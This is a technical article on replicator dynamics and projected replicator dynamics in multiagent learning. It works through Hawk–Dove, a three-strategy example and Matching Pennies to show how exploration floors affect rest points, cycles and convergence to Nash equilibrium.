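# Projected replicator dynamics and exploration in learning algorithms for normal-form games

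## Games, Nash equilibrium and the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics are a rule for how a mix of strategies changes over time. The proportional growth rate of each strategy's share equals its payoff minus the average payoff, so strategies that earn more than average gain share and those that earn less lose it. Two mathematicians wrote the rule in 1978 to study conflicts between animals. Economists and computer scientists later showed that several simple learning algorithms follow it closely when they adjust in small steps.

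*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, introduced projected replicator dynamics (PRD), a variant of the replicator equation that keeps every strategy at or above a small minimum probability. The paper used PRD inside an algorithm that trains several agents together. The minimum is a form of exploration because the learner keeps playing strategies that currently look poor. Whether this kind of learning reaches a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution to a game, depends heavily on the game and on what counts as reaching it.

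### Payoffs, best responses and NashConv

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a table of payoffs for every combination of strategies. In Hawk–Dove, a small example from biology, two animals contest a resource, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets the value of the resource at 2 and the loss from injury at 4, so two Hawks each have an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Hawk takes the whole resource from a Dove, and two Doves share it. In each cell of the payoff table, the row player's payoff comes first.

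| | Column plays Hawk | Column plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row plays Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and the set of all mixed strategies is the simplex. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single choice. The row player's mixed strategy is $x$ and the column player's is $y$, so $x_H$ is the probability that the row player plays Hawk. If $A$ is the row player's payoff table, the row player's expected payoff against $y$ is $(Ay)_i$ from playing strategy $i$ and $x^\top A y$ from playing $x$.

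A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. If the column player plays Hawk with probability $y_H$, the row player earns $2 - 3y_H$ from Hawk and $1 - y_H$ from Dove. Hawk is the best response when $y_H$ is below one half, Dove when it is above, and the two tie at one half.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Equivalently, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability earns that player at least as much as any other. Hawk–Dove has three equilibria. In two of them, one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. In the third, both players choose each strategy with probability one half, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. The first two are strict, which means that a player who deviates alone does worse. The mixed equilibrium is not strict,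 because both strategies earn the same against the opponent's mix, so a player can change their probabilities without changing their expected payoff.

A player's regret is the most it could gain by deviating alone. (The literature on online learning also uses the word for a running total over many rounds, measured against the best fixed strategy in hindsight; "no-regret" algorithms keep the average of that total near zero.) Adding up the players' regrets gives the measure that Lanctot and colleagues use, NashConv:

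$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the whole profile, $\sigma_{-i}$ is everyone's strategy except player $i$'s, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

If the row player plays Hawk with probability 0.2 and the column player plays it with probability 0.4, Hawk earns the row player 0.8 and Dove earns 0.6. The row player's average payoff is 0.64, so its regret is 0.16. Hawk earns the column player 1.4 and Dove earns 0.8, for an average of 1.04 and a regret of 0.36. NashConv is the sum of the two regrets, 0.52. It is measured in units of payoff, so doubling every entry in the payoff table doubles it, and comparing it across games means little without rescaling.

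### One equation, two versions

For two players with payoff tables $A$ and $B$, the replicator equation is

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big[(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\big], \qquad \dot{y}_j = y_j\big[(x^\top B)_j - x^\top B y\big].$$

The dot means rate of change over time. Each bracket is a strategy's payoff minus the player's average payoff, and multiplying it by the strategy's probability makes this difference the strategy's proportional growth rate. The changes across a player's strategies add up to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one.

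A computer has to take finite steps. From the profile above, with a step size of 0.1, the row player's Hawk probability changes at the rate 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.64) = 0.032, so one step takes it from 0.2 to 0.2032. The column player's changes at the rate 0.4 × (1.4 − 1.04) = 0.144 and goes from 0.4 to 0.4144. Both players play Hawk more often at first, but the column player's Hawk probability is higher, and once it passes one half, the row player does better by giving way. In continuous time, the row player's Hawk probability peaks at about 0.21 and then falls towards zero while the column player's climbs towards one, so play approaches one of the two strict equilibria.

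The older version of the equation has a single population whose members meet each other at random:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\big].$$

In Hawk–Dove, the single-population replicator equation reduces to $\dot{x}_H = x_H(1 - x_H)(1 - 2x_H)$. The Hawk share $x_H$ rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so the population settles at the half-and-half mixture from any start that contains both types. With two separate players and the same payoffs, the mixed equilibrium repels them unless they start with exactly equal Hawk probabilities. The single-population equation is the two-player equation for players who always hold identical strategies, and in this game the mixed equilibrium is unstable only to differences between the players' strategies. A convergence result for one version therefore does not carry over to the other. Learning algorithms with a separate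 strategy for each player correspond to the two-player version.

### From breeding to learning

The equation came out of population biology. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wanted a model of motion to go with an existing definition of a stable population, which described resistance to a small group of deviants without describing how the population moves. They assumed that each individual uses one strategy all its life and passes it to its offspring. Let $n_i$ individuals use strategy $i$, let $N$ be the total, and let $n_i$ grow at rate $r_i$. The share $s_i = n_i/N$ then changes at the rate

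$$\dot{s}_i = s_i(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average growth rate. Reading payoff as growth rate gives the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker allowed from the start that shares might change for another reason, namely that individuals switch to strategies that are doing well.

Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, made that second reading precise for a learner who knows very little. The learner does not see the payoff table or the opponent's choice, only its own payoff $u$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After playing strategy $a$ it moves a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards playing $a$ for certain:

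$$x_a \leftarrow x_a + \alpha u(1 - x_a), \qquad x_b \leftarrow x_b - \alpha u\, x_b \quad \text{for every other } b.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a payoff of 0.8 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.54. This rule, known as Cross learning, never compares a payoff with an average, yet the comparison appears as soon as one works out the expected change. Strategy $a$ comes up with probability $x_a$ and then gains; some other strategy $b$ comes up with probability $x_b$ and then $a$ loses. Writing $v_a$ for the expected payoff of $a$ against the opponents' current play,

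$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_a] = \alpha\Big[x_a(1 - x_a)v_a - \sum_{b \neq a} x_b x_a v_b\Big] = \alpha\, x_a\Big[v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the replicator equation times $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the learner's strategy changes little over many plays, so the randomness in them averages out. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the theorem, the learning process tracks the equation over any fixed, finite period. This leaves open where a learner with a fixed step size ends up in the long run, which matters for questions about equilibrium.

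Exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, lead to the same equation by a different route. Here the learner keeps a score $s_a$ for each strategy, the running total of what that strategy would have earned, and plays each strategy in proportion to the exponential of its score. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, derive the link by differentiating. It takes two lines if one starts from the logarithm:

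$$\log x_a = s_a - \log \sum_b e^{s_b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\dot{x}_a}{x_a} = \dot{s}_a - \sum_b x_b \dot{s}_b.$$

Scores accumulate payoffs, so $\dot{s}_a = v_a$, and multiplying through by $x_a$ gives the replicator equation exactly. In discrete steps of size $\delta$, with $\bar{v}$ for the average payoff, the link is an approximation:

$$x_a' = \frac{x_a e^{\delta v_a}}{\sum_b x_b e^{\delta v_b}} \approx \frac{x_a(1 + \delta v_a)}{1 + \delta \bar{v}} \approx x_a\big[1 + \delta(v_a - \bar{v})\big].$$

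For the Hawk–Dove step computed earlier, exponential weights give 0.2032 and 0.4145, and the plain replicator step gives 0.2032 and 0.4144. The middle expression is also Taylor and Jonker's rule for populations with separate generations, where $\delta v_a$ is the growth per generation.

Taylor and Jonker describe a three-strategy game in which solutions of the continuous equation spiral slowly into the equal mixture. The version with separate generations does not converge to it, because each step lands slightly outside the curve and these small errors add up. A proof about the differential equation is therefore good evidence about an algorithm with small steps, but it does not guarantee the same behavior at any particular step size.

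### Rest points, and strategies that cannot come back

A rest point is a profile at which nothing changes. Each strategy's rate of change has its current probability as a factor, so a strategy at probability zero stays there however well it would do. The same holds for the learning rules. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner with two actions stops changing once either probability reaches zero.

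Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. The strategies in use all earn the player's average, so their brackets vanish, and the unused ones have probability zero. The converse fails, because the equation never checks how an unused strategy would have done. What it requires at rest is only that the strategies in use earn the same, which is how Taylor and Jonker defined an "equilibrium state". Any combination of pure strategies passes that test trivially. Hawk–Dove has five rest points under the two-player equation:

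| Rest point | NashConv | Nash equilibrium | Play that starts nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, Hawk | 2 | no | moves away |
| Dove, Dove | 2 | no | moves away |
| Hawk, Dove | 0 | yes, strict | returns |
| Dove, Hawk | 0 | yes, strict | returns |
| Both half and half | 0 | yes, mixed | moves away, unless the players are exactly equal |

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm list the general facts behind the table. If play starts with every probability positive and converges to a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. Near a limit that is not an equilibrium, some strategy whose probability is going to zero would earn more than the average by a fixed margin, so its probability would instead grow exponentially. Similar reasoning shows that any stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A rest point is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close. Strict equilibria are stable and also attract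 all play that starts near them. Neither property is guaranteed for mixed equilibria, as the last row of the table shows.

Under the continuous equation, a strategy that starts with positive probability never reaches zero, and the false rest points on the edge of the simplex repel anything that starts inside, so exploration might seem unnecessary. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, accordingly start all their learners with strictly positive probabilities.

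The lower a strategy's probability falls, the longer the strategy takes to recover. Suppose a strategy's probability has fallen to one in a million, and circumstances change so that it now earns 0.5 more than the average. Its probability grows at rate 0.5, so reaching one in ten takes about 23 units of time, or 230 steps of size 0.1, during which the player hardly uses its best option. If the computer rounds tiny numbers to zero, the strategy might never return. A minimum probability of one in a hundred shortens the recovery to about 46 steps.

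Learners that see only their own payoffs have a second reason to explore. To run exponential weights, they must estimate what each strategy would have earned, and the usual estimate divides the payoff received by the probability of the strategy played. If a strategy has a probability of one in a thousand, a payoff of 1 adds 1,000 to its score when it is played and nothing is added otherwise. If the probability is zero, the learner never plays the strategy and so cannot estimate its payoff.

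Lanctot and colleagues were also concerned with how well their agents learned. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of existing ones. If the mixture drops most of the existing policies, the new policy gets no practice against them, and the researchers worried that it would overfit to one particular equilibrium and play badly elsewhere. As a compromise, they set a minimum probability for every policy. However, a player who must give every strategy a positive probability cannot exactly play an equilibrium that requires some strategy to have probability zero.

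### What counts as convergence

Claims that a learning rule "converges" can mean quite different things. The strongest kind concerns the current strategy, the one a player would use if learning stopped now; machine-learning papers call this last-iterate convergence. A weaker kind concerns the time average, the mean of all the mixed strategies played so far:

$$\bar{x}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x(t)\,dt.$$

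If the current strategy converges, so does the average, but the average can converge while the current strategy cycles forever. This is typical in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, when the equilibrium uses every strategy. In Garrido-Merchán's survey of learning rules, multiplicative weights has a guarantee only for the average, and gradient-based learning reaches equilibrium in the current strategy only in games with a special "monotone" structure. The average is a usable solution if the player stores it and plays it, but it is lost if only the final policy of a training run is saved.

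Payoffs recorded during training don't reliably show whether the learners have converged or are cycling. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two identical learners can cycle through strategies while both earn zero throughout, so a graph of their payoffs looks as if they had converged. NashConv stays above zero along such a cycle when computed on the current strategies, but it can fall to zero when computed on their averages over time.

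Convergence is local if it holds from every starting point close enough to the equilibrium, and global if it holds from every starting point with all probabilities positive. Starting points with a zero probability are excluded for the reason given above. In one population, Hawk–Dove converges globally to its mixed equilibrium. With two players, each strict equilibrium is reached from only some starting points, and the player who starts out more aggressive becomes the Hawk.

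Local convergence can also depend on a single number in the payoff table. Taylor and Jonker studied a one-population game with the payoff rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3). For α between −8 and 8.5, the game has a rest point at which the population uses all three strategies, and that point is a Nash equilibrium. The point attracts nearby play when α is below 3 and repels it when α is above 3.

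A learning rule that explores may converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. NashConv at that point measures how much the players could still gain by deviating.

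## How projected replicator dynamics work, with a three-strategy example

In PRD, each player repeatedly takes a small replicator step. If the step pushes any probability below the floor, the player then moves to the nearest mixed strategy that satisfies the floor. This projection affects whether learning converges and where.

### The step and the projection

For a player with $n$ strategies, Lanctot and colleagues define the set of permitted mixed strategies, which they call the exploratory simplex, as

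$$\Delta_\gamma = \Big\{x : x_k \ge \frac{\gamma}{n} \text{ for every } k,\ \sum_k x_k = 1\Big\}.$$

The update is

$$x \leftarrow P(x + \delta\,\dot{x}), \qquad P(z) = \arg\min_{x' \in \Delta_\gamma} \lVert x' - z \rVert,$$

where $\dot{x}$ comes from the two-player replicator equation, $\delta$ is the step size and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. The other player does the same with $y$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the floor, and $\gamma = 1$ forces uniform play. Lanctot and colleagues used a step size of 0.01. The definition has stayed put since 2017: *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates PRD with the same floor and the same nearest-point projection.

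Suppose there are three strategies, the floor is 0.1, and a replicator step has produced (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). The third probability is 0.02 too low. Subtracting 0.01 from each of the other two and adding the total to the third gives the nearest permitted point, (0.67, 0.23, 0.10). The subtraction is split equally because this minimises the sum of the squared changes, and therefore the straight-line distance.

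Equal shares do not always work. From (0.85, 0.105, 0.045), taking 0.0275 from each of the first two would push the second below the floor. The second therefore stops at 0.1, the first covers the rest, and the result is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). *Simplex*, an online reference page on projections, gives a recipe that handles both cases when the lower bound is zero. It subtracts one number from every coordinate, replaces negative results by zero, and chooses the number so that the total comes out right. To find that number, sort the coordinates from largest to smallest, $\tilde u_1 \ge \dots \ge \tilde u_n$, and compute

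$$\max_m \frac{\tilde u_1 + \dots + \tilde u_m - \xi}{m},$$

where $\xi$ is the required total. For PRD one first subtracts the floor from every coordinate, projects with $\xi = 1 - \gamma$, and adds the floor back. In the second example the candidates are 0.05, 0.0275 and 0, so the number is 0.05.

### Why the designers forced exploration

Lanctot and colleagues built PRD as a meta-strategy solver, the part of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) that computes the mixture of policies used in training. They were concerned about overfitting to one equilibrium in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. They also objected to fictitious play because it weights all past policies equally, regardless of quality, and so, in their view, can sharpen the mixture only by generating the same best responses again. PRD gives better policies more weight while keeping some weight on every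 policy.

PRD was one of three solvers they tried. The other two, Hedge and regret matching (which plays each strategy in proportion to its accumulated positive regret), reach the same minimum by another route. They compute a mixed strategy $\sigma$ as usual and then play

$$\sigma' = \frac{\gamma}{n} + (1 - \gamma)\sigma,$$

so that every strategy receives a slice of uniform play at all times. PRD intervenes only when a probability would fall below the floor. Lanctot and colleagues describe this as "directing exploration", in contrast to older versions of the replicator equation with mutation terms, which pull play towards uniformity everywhere.

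That description is accurate as long as no probability is at the floor, because payoffs alone then drive the change. It is less accurate once the floor binds, because the projection subtracts the same amount from the probability of every strategy above the floor, whatever its payoff. Subtracting 0.01 removes about 1 percent of a probability of 0.8 but 5 percent of a probability of 0.2, so the projection favours strategies that are already common.

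### Where the process comes to rest

Write $u_k$ for the payoff of strategy $k$ against the opponent's current play, $\bar u$ for the player's average payoff and $\varepsilon = \gamma/n$ for the floor. The replicator step adds $\delta x_k(u_k - \bar u)$ to each probability, and the projection takes a common amount, $\delta\lambda$, from each strategy that stays above the floor. At a rest point the two cancel:

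$$x_k(u_k - \bar u) = \lambda \quad \text{if } x_k > \varepsilon, \qquad\qquad x_k(u_k - \bar u) \le \lambda \quad \text{if } x_k = \varepsilon.$$

Replicator changes sum to zero across a player's strategies, which fixes the size of $\lambda$. If $m$ strategies are above the floor,

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_{k \text{ at the floor}} (\bar u - u_k).$$

This is the growth needed to offset the decline of the strategies at the floor, divided equally among the others. It cannot be negative, because then every strategy's change would be negative and the changes could not sum to zero. Rearranging the first condition gives

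$$u_k = \bar u + \frac{\lambda}{x_k} \quad \text{for every strategy above the floor.}$$

Rarer strategies must therefore earn more than common ones for the process to stand still. In an equilibrium of the floor-constrained game, where players may choose only mixed strategies that respect the floor, any strategy above the floor must instead be a best response, so all of them earn the same. The two requirements agree only if $\lambda$ is zero, which means that all the player's strategies earn the same, or if the strategies above the floor have equal probabilities.

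Worse, the second condition means that a floor intended to keep good strategies available can hold one down if another strategy is bad enough. Take a single player whose three strategies always earn 0, 0.1 and −10, with a floor of 0.1 and current play at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The average payoff is −0.99, and the replicator rates of change are 0.792, 0.109 and −0.901. Keeping the third strategy at its floor requires adding 0.901 to its rate and subtracting the same total from the other two. An equal split would take about 0.45 from the second strategy's rate, which is more than 0.109, so that strategy stays at its floor too. The rest of the adjustment cancels the first strategy's growth, and PRD stays at this point permanently, with the best strategy at its minimum.

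The problem arises because PRD projects replicator changes, which already contain the factor $x_k$. Projecting the payoffs instead subtracts a common number from them, so a rest point can occur only where the strategies in use have equal payoffs. *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) compares the replicator equation with a projection dynamic of this kind, whose rest points are therefore the Nash equilibria. Despite its name, this dynamic is a different rule from PRD and has no floor. *The Replicator Dynamics of Generalized Nash Games* (Lequyer and Cojocaru) uses an analogy with projected systems to extend the replicator equation to games in which the players face constraints. It also starts from a system whose rest points are equilibria of the constrained game.

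### A game with a useless third row

The following game shows the gap in numbers. The row player chooses A, B or C and the column player chooses L or R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

C gives the row player a lower payoff than either A or B, whatever the column player does. With C removed, the row player wants to match (A with L, B with R) and the column player wants to avoid a match, so no combination of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player plays A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and the column player plays L and R with probability 0.5 each.

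Now put a floor of 0.1 under each row, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.3$, and let the column player follow the plain replicator equation. C falls to its floor and stays there, leaving 0.9 for A and B. The column player earns $3x_B$ from L and $x_A$ from R, and stops adjusting only when these are equal, so $x_A = 0.675$ and $x_B = 0.225$. Because A is three times as common as B, the row player's rest condition requires B's payoff to exceed the average by three times as much as A's does. With $y_L$ for the probability of L, the row player's average payoff is $0.45y_L + 0.125$, and the condition becomes

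$$3(0.55y_L - 0.125) = 0.875 - 1.45y_L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_L = \frac{1.25}{3.1} \approx 0.403.$$

| | PRD rest point | Floor-constrained equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 0.675, 0.225, 0.1 | 0.675, 0.225, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Probability of L | 0.403 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff of A | 0.403 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff of B | 0.597 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Row player's average payoff | 0.306 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
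| Row player's regret | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |

The column player is indifferent at all three points and has no regret, so the last row is also NashConv. The floor alone accounts for a regret of 0.15, since the row player must use C a tenth of the time. Regret is nearly twice as high at the PRD rest point. There, the row player could gain 0.11 without breaking the floor by moving probability from A to B, so the point is not an equilibrium of the floor-constrained game either. The distortion appears in the column player's probabilities, which differ between the first two columns of the table, while the row player's stay the same.

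### Why play moves away from the rest point

A rest point matters little if learning never approaches it. To see what happens nearby, let $d = x_A - x_B$ and $s = y_L - y_R$. With C at its floor and small steps, the process follows

$$\dot d = 0.15\,d + \tfrac12 s(0.9 - d^2), \qquad \dot s = \tfrac12(1 - s^2)(0.9 - 2d),$$

as long as A and B are both above the floor. The rest point is $d = 0.45$, $s = -0.194$. Let $D$ and $S$ be small deviations from it. Keeping only the terms proportional to them gives

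$$\dot D \approx 0.237D + 0.349S, \qquad \dot S \approx -0.963D.$$

The eigenvalues of this linear system are $0.119 \pm 0.567i$. The imaginary part makes play circle the rest point once every 11 units of time. The positive real part makes a small deviation grow to about 3.7 times its size with each turn, so the rest point repels nearby play.

This happens because the coefficient 0.237 is positive. If B becomes a little rarer, the projection subtracts the same amount from a smaller share, so B becomes rarer still. A smaller floor weakens the effect without removing it. With a floor of 0.01, the rest point has L at 0.490 and a row regret of 0.030, still twice that of the corresponding floor-constrained equilibrium. Deviations from the rest point grow by about 14 percent per turn.

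Growth stops only when the floor intervenes again. Dulac's criterion, a standard test for closed loops in two-dimensional systems, rules out any loop along which A and B both stay above their floors: after one divides both rates of change by $(0.9 - d^2)(1 - s^2)$, their divergence is positive everywhere. Play therefore spirals out until A or B reaches the floor, and from there it joins a single repeating cycle. Numerical integration puts the length of that cycle at about 16 units of time. A swings between 0.33 and 0.8 and L between 0.10 and 0.92, and B spends about two fifths of the cycle at its floor. (A column floor from the same $\gamma$ would be 0.15. It would leave the rest point where it is but would cut off the lowest values of L.)

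The time average is much better than the current strategies. Over a full cycle, the row player's probabilities average exactly 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1, because otherwise the column player's log-odds would not return to their starting value. L averages about 0.50, so the averaged profile has a regret just above 0.15, close to that of the floor-constrained equilibrium. The rule does not guarantee this closeness for L. If a learner stayed exactly at the rest point, L would average 0.403.

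### Clipping and renormalising

A simpler way to enforce a floor is to raise any probability below it to the floor, and then scale the others down proportionally so that the total is one. The table shows both methods applied to a replicator step of size 0.1 from the PRD rest point.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.6750 | 0.2250 | 0.1000 |
| After the replicator step | 0.6815 | 0.2315 | 0.0869 |
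| Nearest-point projection | 0.6750 | 0.2250 | 0.1000 |
| Clipping and renormalising | 0.6718 | 0.2282 | 0.1000 |

The nearest-point projection takes 0.0065 from both A and B and returns play to where it was. Scaling takes three times as much from A as from B, because A is three times as common, so B gains ground, as it should when it earns more. (A cruder version divides all three probabilities by their total, which leaves C slightly below the floor, at 0.0987. The difference disappears as the step size shrinks.)

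Scaling reduces the proportional growth rates of the strategies above the floor by the same amount, where projection reduces their absolute rates of change by the same amount. They therefore stand still only when their payoffs are equal, and in this game the rest point moves to the floor-constrained equilibrium, with L at 0.5. The equation for $d$ becomes

$$\dot d = \tfrac12 s\Big(0.9 - \frac{d^2}{0.9}\Big),$$

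without the term $0.15d$ that reinforced deviations. Nothing pulls play inwards, however. As long as A and B stay above the floor, the quantity

$$2.7\log x_A + 0.9\log x_B + \log y_L + \log y_R$$

remains constant, which keeps play on a closed loop around the equilibrium. These cycles are neutral: a small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring loop, where it stays. The time average over each loop is exactly the floor-constrained equilibrium. In discrete steps of size 0.01, small loops widen by about 2 percent per turn, a consequence of the step size of the kind that Taylor and Jonker noticed in 1978.

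Combining replicator steps with the uniform mixing that Lanctot and colleagues used in their other solvers would also restore equal payoffs. The player would use the replicator equation to update $\sigma$ based on the payoffs of its strategies, with no correction afterwards, and would play $\sigma'$. So the odd rest point results from the nearest-point rule, and other ways of imposing the same minimum avoid it.

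Code called PRD may use either method of enforcing the floor. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes a widely used software framework for reinforcement learning in games. The PRD module in DeepMind's source code for the framework has a function named for projection onto the simplex. A separate solver, which finds Nash equilibria by integer programming, also uses this function to turn its numerical output into valid mixed strategies. Anyone comparing results needs to check which method each run used, since in the game above one gives an outward spiral and the other gives neutral cycles.

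### The missing link with Nash equilibrium

Lanctot and colleagues introduced PRD without a convergence theorem. Two years later, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that projection "potentially severs the connection between replicator dynamics and Nash equilibria". The three-row game confirms this suspicion for the nearest-point rule with a fixed floor, where the lost connection concerns both where the process rests and whether it converges.

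Muller and colleagues did not prove a replacement result, but they proposed a restricted variant, single-mutation PRD, and suggested that it resembles the ranking method α-Rank. In this variant, each player starts with at most two strategies in use, so its mixed strategy lies on an edge of the simplex, and play follows the ordinary replicator equation. The player is close to a corner when one strategy reaches a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small threshold, not the step size. After a random waiting time, long on average, a strategy drawn uniformly at random replaces the rare one. If the new strategy does better, it takes over and play moves along a new edge to another corner.

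α-Rank describes a similar journey without simulating the motion along the edges. It builds a graph with one node for every combination of pure strategies. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player changes strategy and gains by it. A random walk then moves around the graph. If a switch changes the player's payoff by $\Delta \neq 0$, the walk makes that switch with probability

$$\eta\,\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m\Delta}},$$

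where $\eta$ is one over the number of possible single-player switches, $m$ is the size of the population in the underlying evolutionary model, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly payoffs steer the walk. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of a profitable switch tends to $\eta$ and that of a harmful one tends to zero. The share of time that the walk spends at each node in the long run is the α-Rank distribution. In the limit, all of it lies on groups of nodes that the walk can enter but not leave by profitable switches.

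In the three-row game, the walk eventually cycles through (A, L), (A, R), (B, R) and (B, L). Each node has exactly one profitable switch, so α-Rank gives each a weight of one quarter. The row player therefore plays A and B half the time each, and the column player does the same with L and R. Against this row player, L earns the column player 1.5 and R earns 0.5, so the column player's regret is 0.5. The Nash equilibrium has A at 0.75 because the column player earns 3 for playing L against B. The limiting form of α-Rank ignores the size of that payoff because it considers only which switches are profitable, not by how much.

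A proof that single-mutation PRD follows α-Rank would therefore not connect it to Nash equilibrium in general. Muller and colleagues do show that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium that uses only strategies with positive α-Rank weight, but this result doesn't determine the strategies' probabilities. Single-mutation PRD also lacks PRD's defining feature, a positive minimum probability for every strategy, because a player with three or more strategies leaves at least one of them at zero. Muller and colleagues call the connection between single-mutation PRD and α-Rank informal and leave its investigation to future work.

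They also name two practical limits that would remain even if someone found a theorem. PRD has to simulate the learning process to get an answer, which takes computing time. The simulated process can also be chaotic, even with two players and two strategies each, which makes it hard to tell how long to wait. They take this result from earlier work by Palaiopanos and colleagues. A continuous flow with one free probability per player has only two dimensions, too few for chaos, so chaos in such small games must come from the size of the steps.

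Their own PRD runs used a much lower exploration floor than the example above, with $\gamma$ set to $10^{-10}$. They started from uniform mixtures, took 50,000 steps of size 0.001, for a total of 50 units of time, and used the time average of the whole run. A strategy that always earned 0.5 less than average would need about 46 units to fall from its uniform share to the floor. The floor therefore hardly affects play unless payoff differences are large, and it barely moves the rest point. The length of the run may matter more. In the three-row game, 50 units cover between three and five turns of the cycle, so the average would depend noticeably on where in a turn the simulation stopped.

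## Matching Pennies: endless cycles and what exploration does to them

In the three-row game, the nearest-point rule itself moved the rest point and drove play away from it. That complication disappears when each player has only two strategies. If one probability is below the floor, raising it to the floor must lower the other by the same amount, so every method of enforcing the floor gives the same result. Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game with two strategies per player, therefore shows what a floor does to a cycle on its own.

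Each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show Heads half the time. From here on, $x$ and $y$ are the row and column players' probabilities of Heads. Heads earns the row player $2y - 1$ and Tails earns $1 - 2y$, and the column player's payoffs are the reverse, so the replicator equations are

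$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Suppose play starts at $x = 0.8$, $y = 0.5$. The column player wants to avoid a match, so $y$ falls. Once $y$ is below one half, Tails becomes better for the row player and $x$ falls too. When $x$ drops below one half, $y$ starts to rise again, and the cycle continues.

### A quantity that never changes

To see that the chase never ends, take the logarithms of $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ and differentiate:

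$$\frac{d}{dt}\log[x(1-x)] = -2(2x-1)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log[y(1-y)] = 2(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

The two rates cancel, so the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and each smaller positive value corresponds to one closed loop around that point, so play that starts on a loop stays on it.

NashConv in this game is $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$. It never reaches zero on a loop, and wide loops also take longer to complete:

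| Highest probability on the loop | Time per turn | NashConv along the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.3 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 7.0 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 0.90 to 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.98 to 1.79 |

Other zero-sum games have a similar constant. If $(x^*, y^*)$ is an interior equilibrium, meaning one that uses every strategy, then under the replicator equation

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[\sum_i x_i^* \log x_i + \sum_j y_j^* \log y_j\Big] = u(x^*, y) - u(x, y^*),$$

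where $x$ and $y$ are again whole mixed strategies and $u$ is the row player's expected payoff. An interior equilibrium strategy makes the opponent indifferent between all its strategies, so both terms on the right equal the same number, the value of the game, and the bracket stays constant. Up to sign and a fixed amount, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium to current play, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

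*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) uses this constant to prove that play is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof also uses the fact that the motion preserves volume in the space of differences between the running scores behind exponential weights. It does so because each player's scores change at rates that depend only on the opponent's strategy. A region of starting points therefore cannot shrink to a single point. In games with more than two strategies, the path need not form a closed loop, but it still cannot converge.

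Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved recurrence for a family of learning rules that includes the projection dynamic, so it does not depend on the exponential form of the rule. Their result also covers networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the probabilities of the strategies that appear in no equilibrium go to zero, and play cycles among the rest. Play converges only when the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

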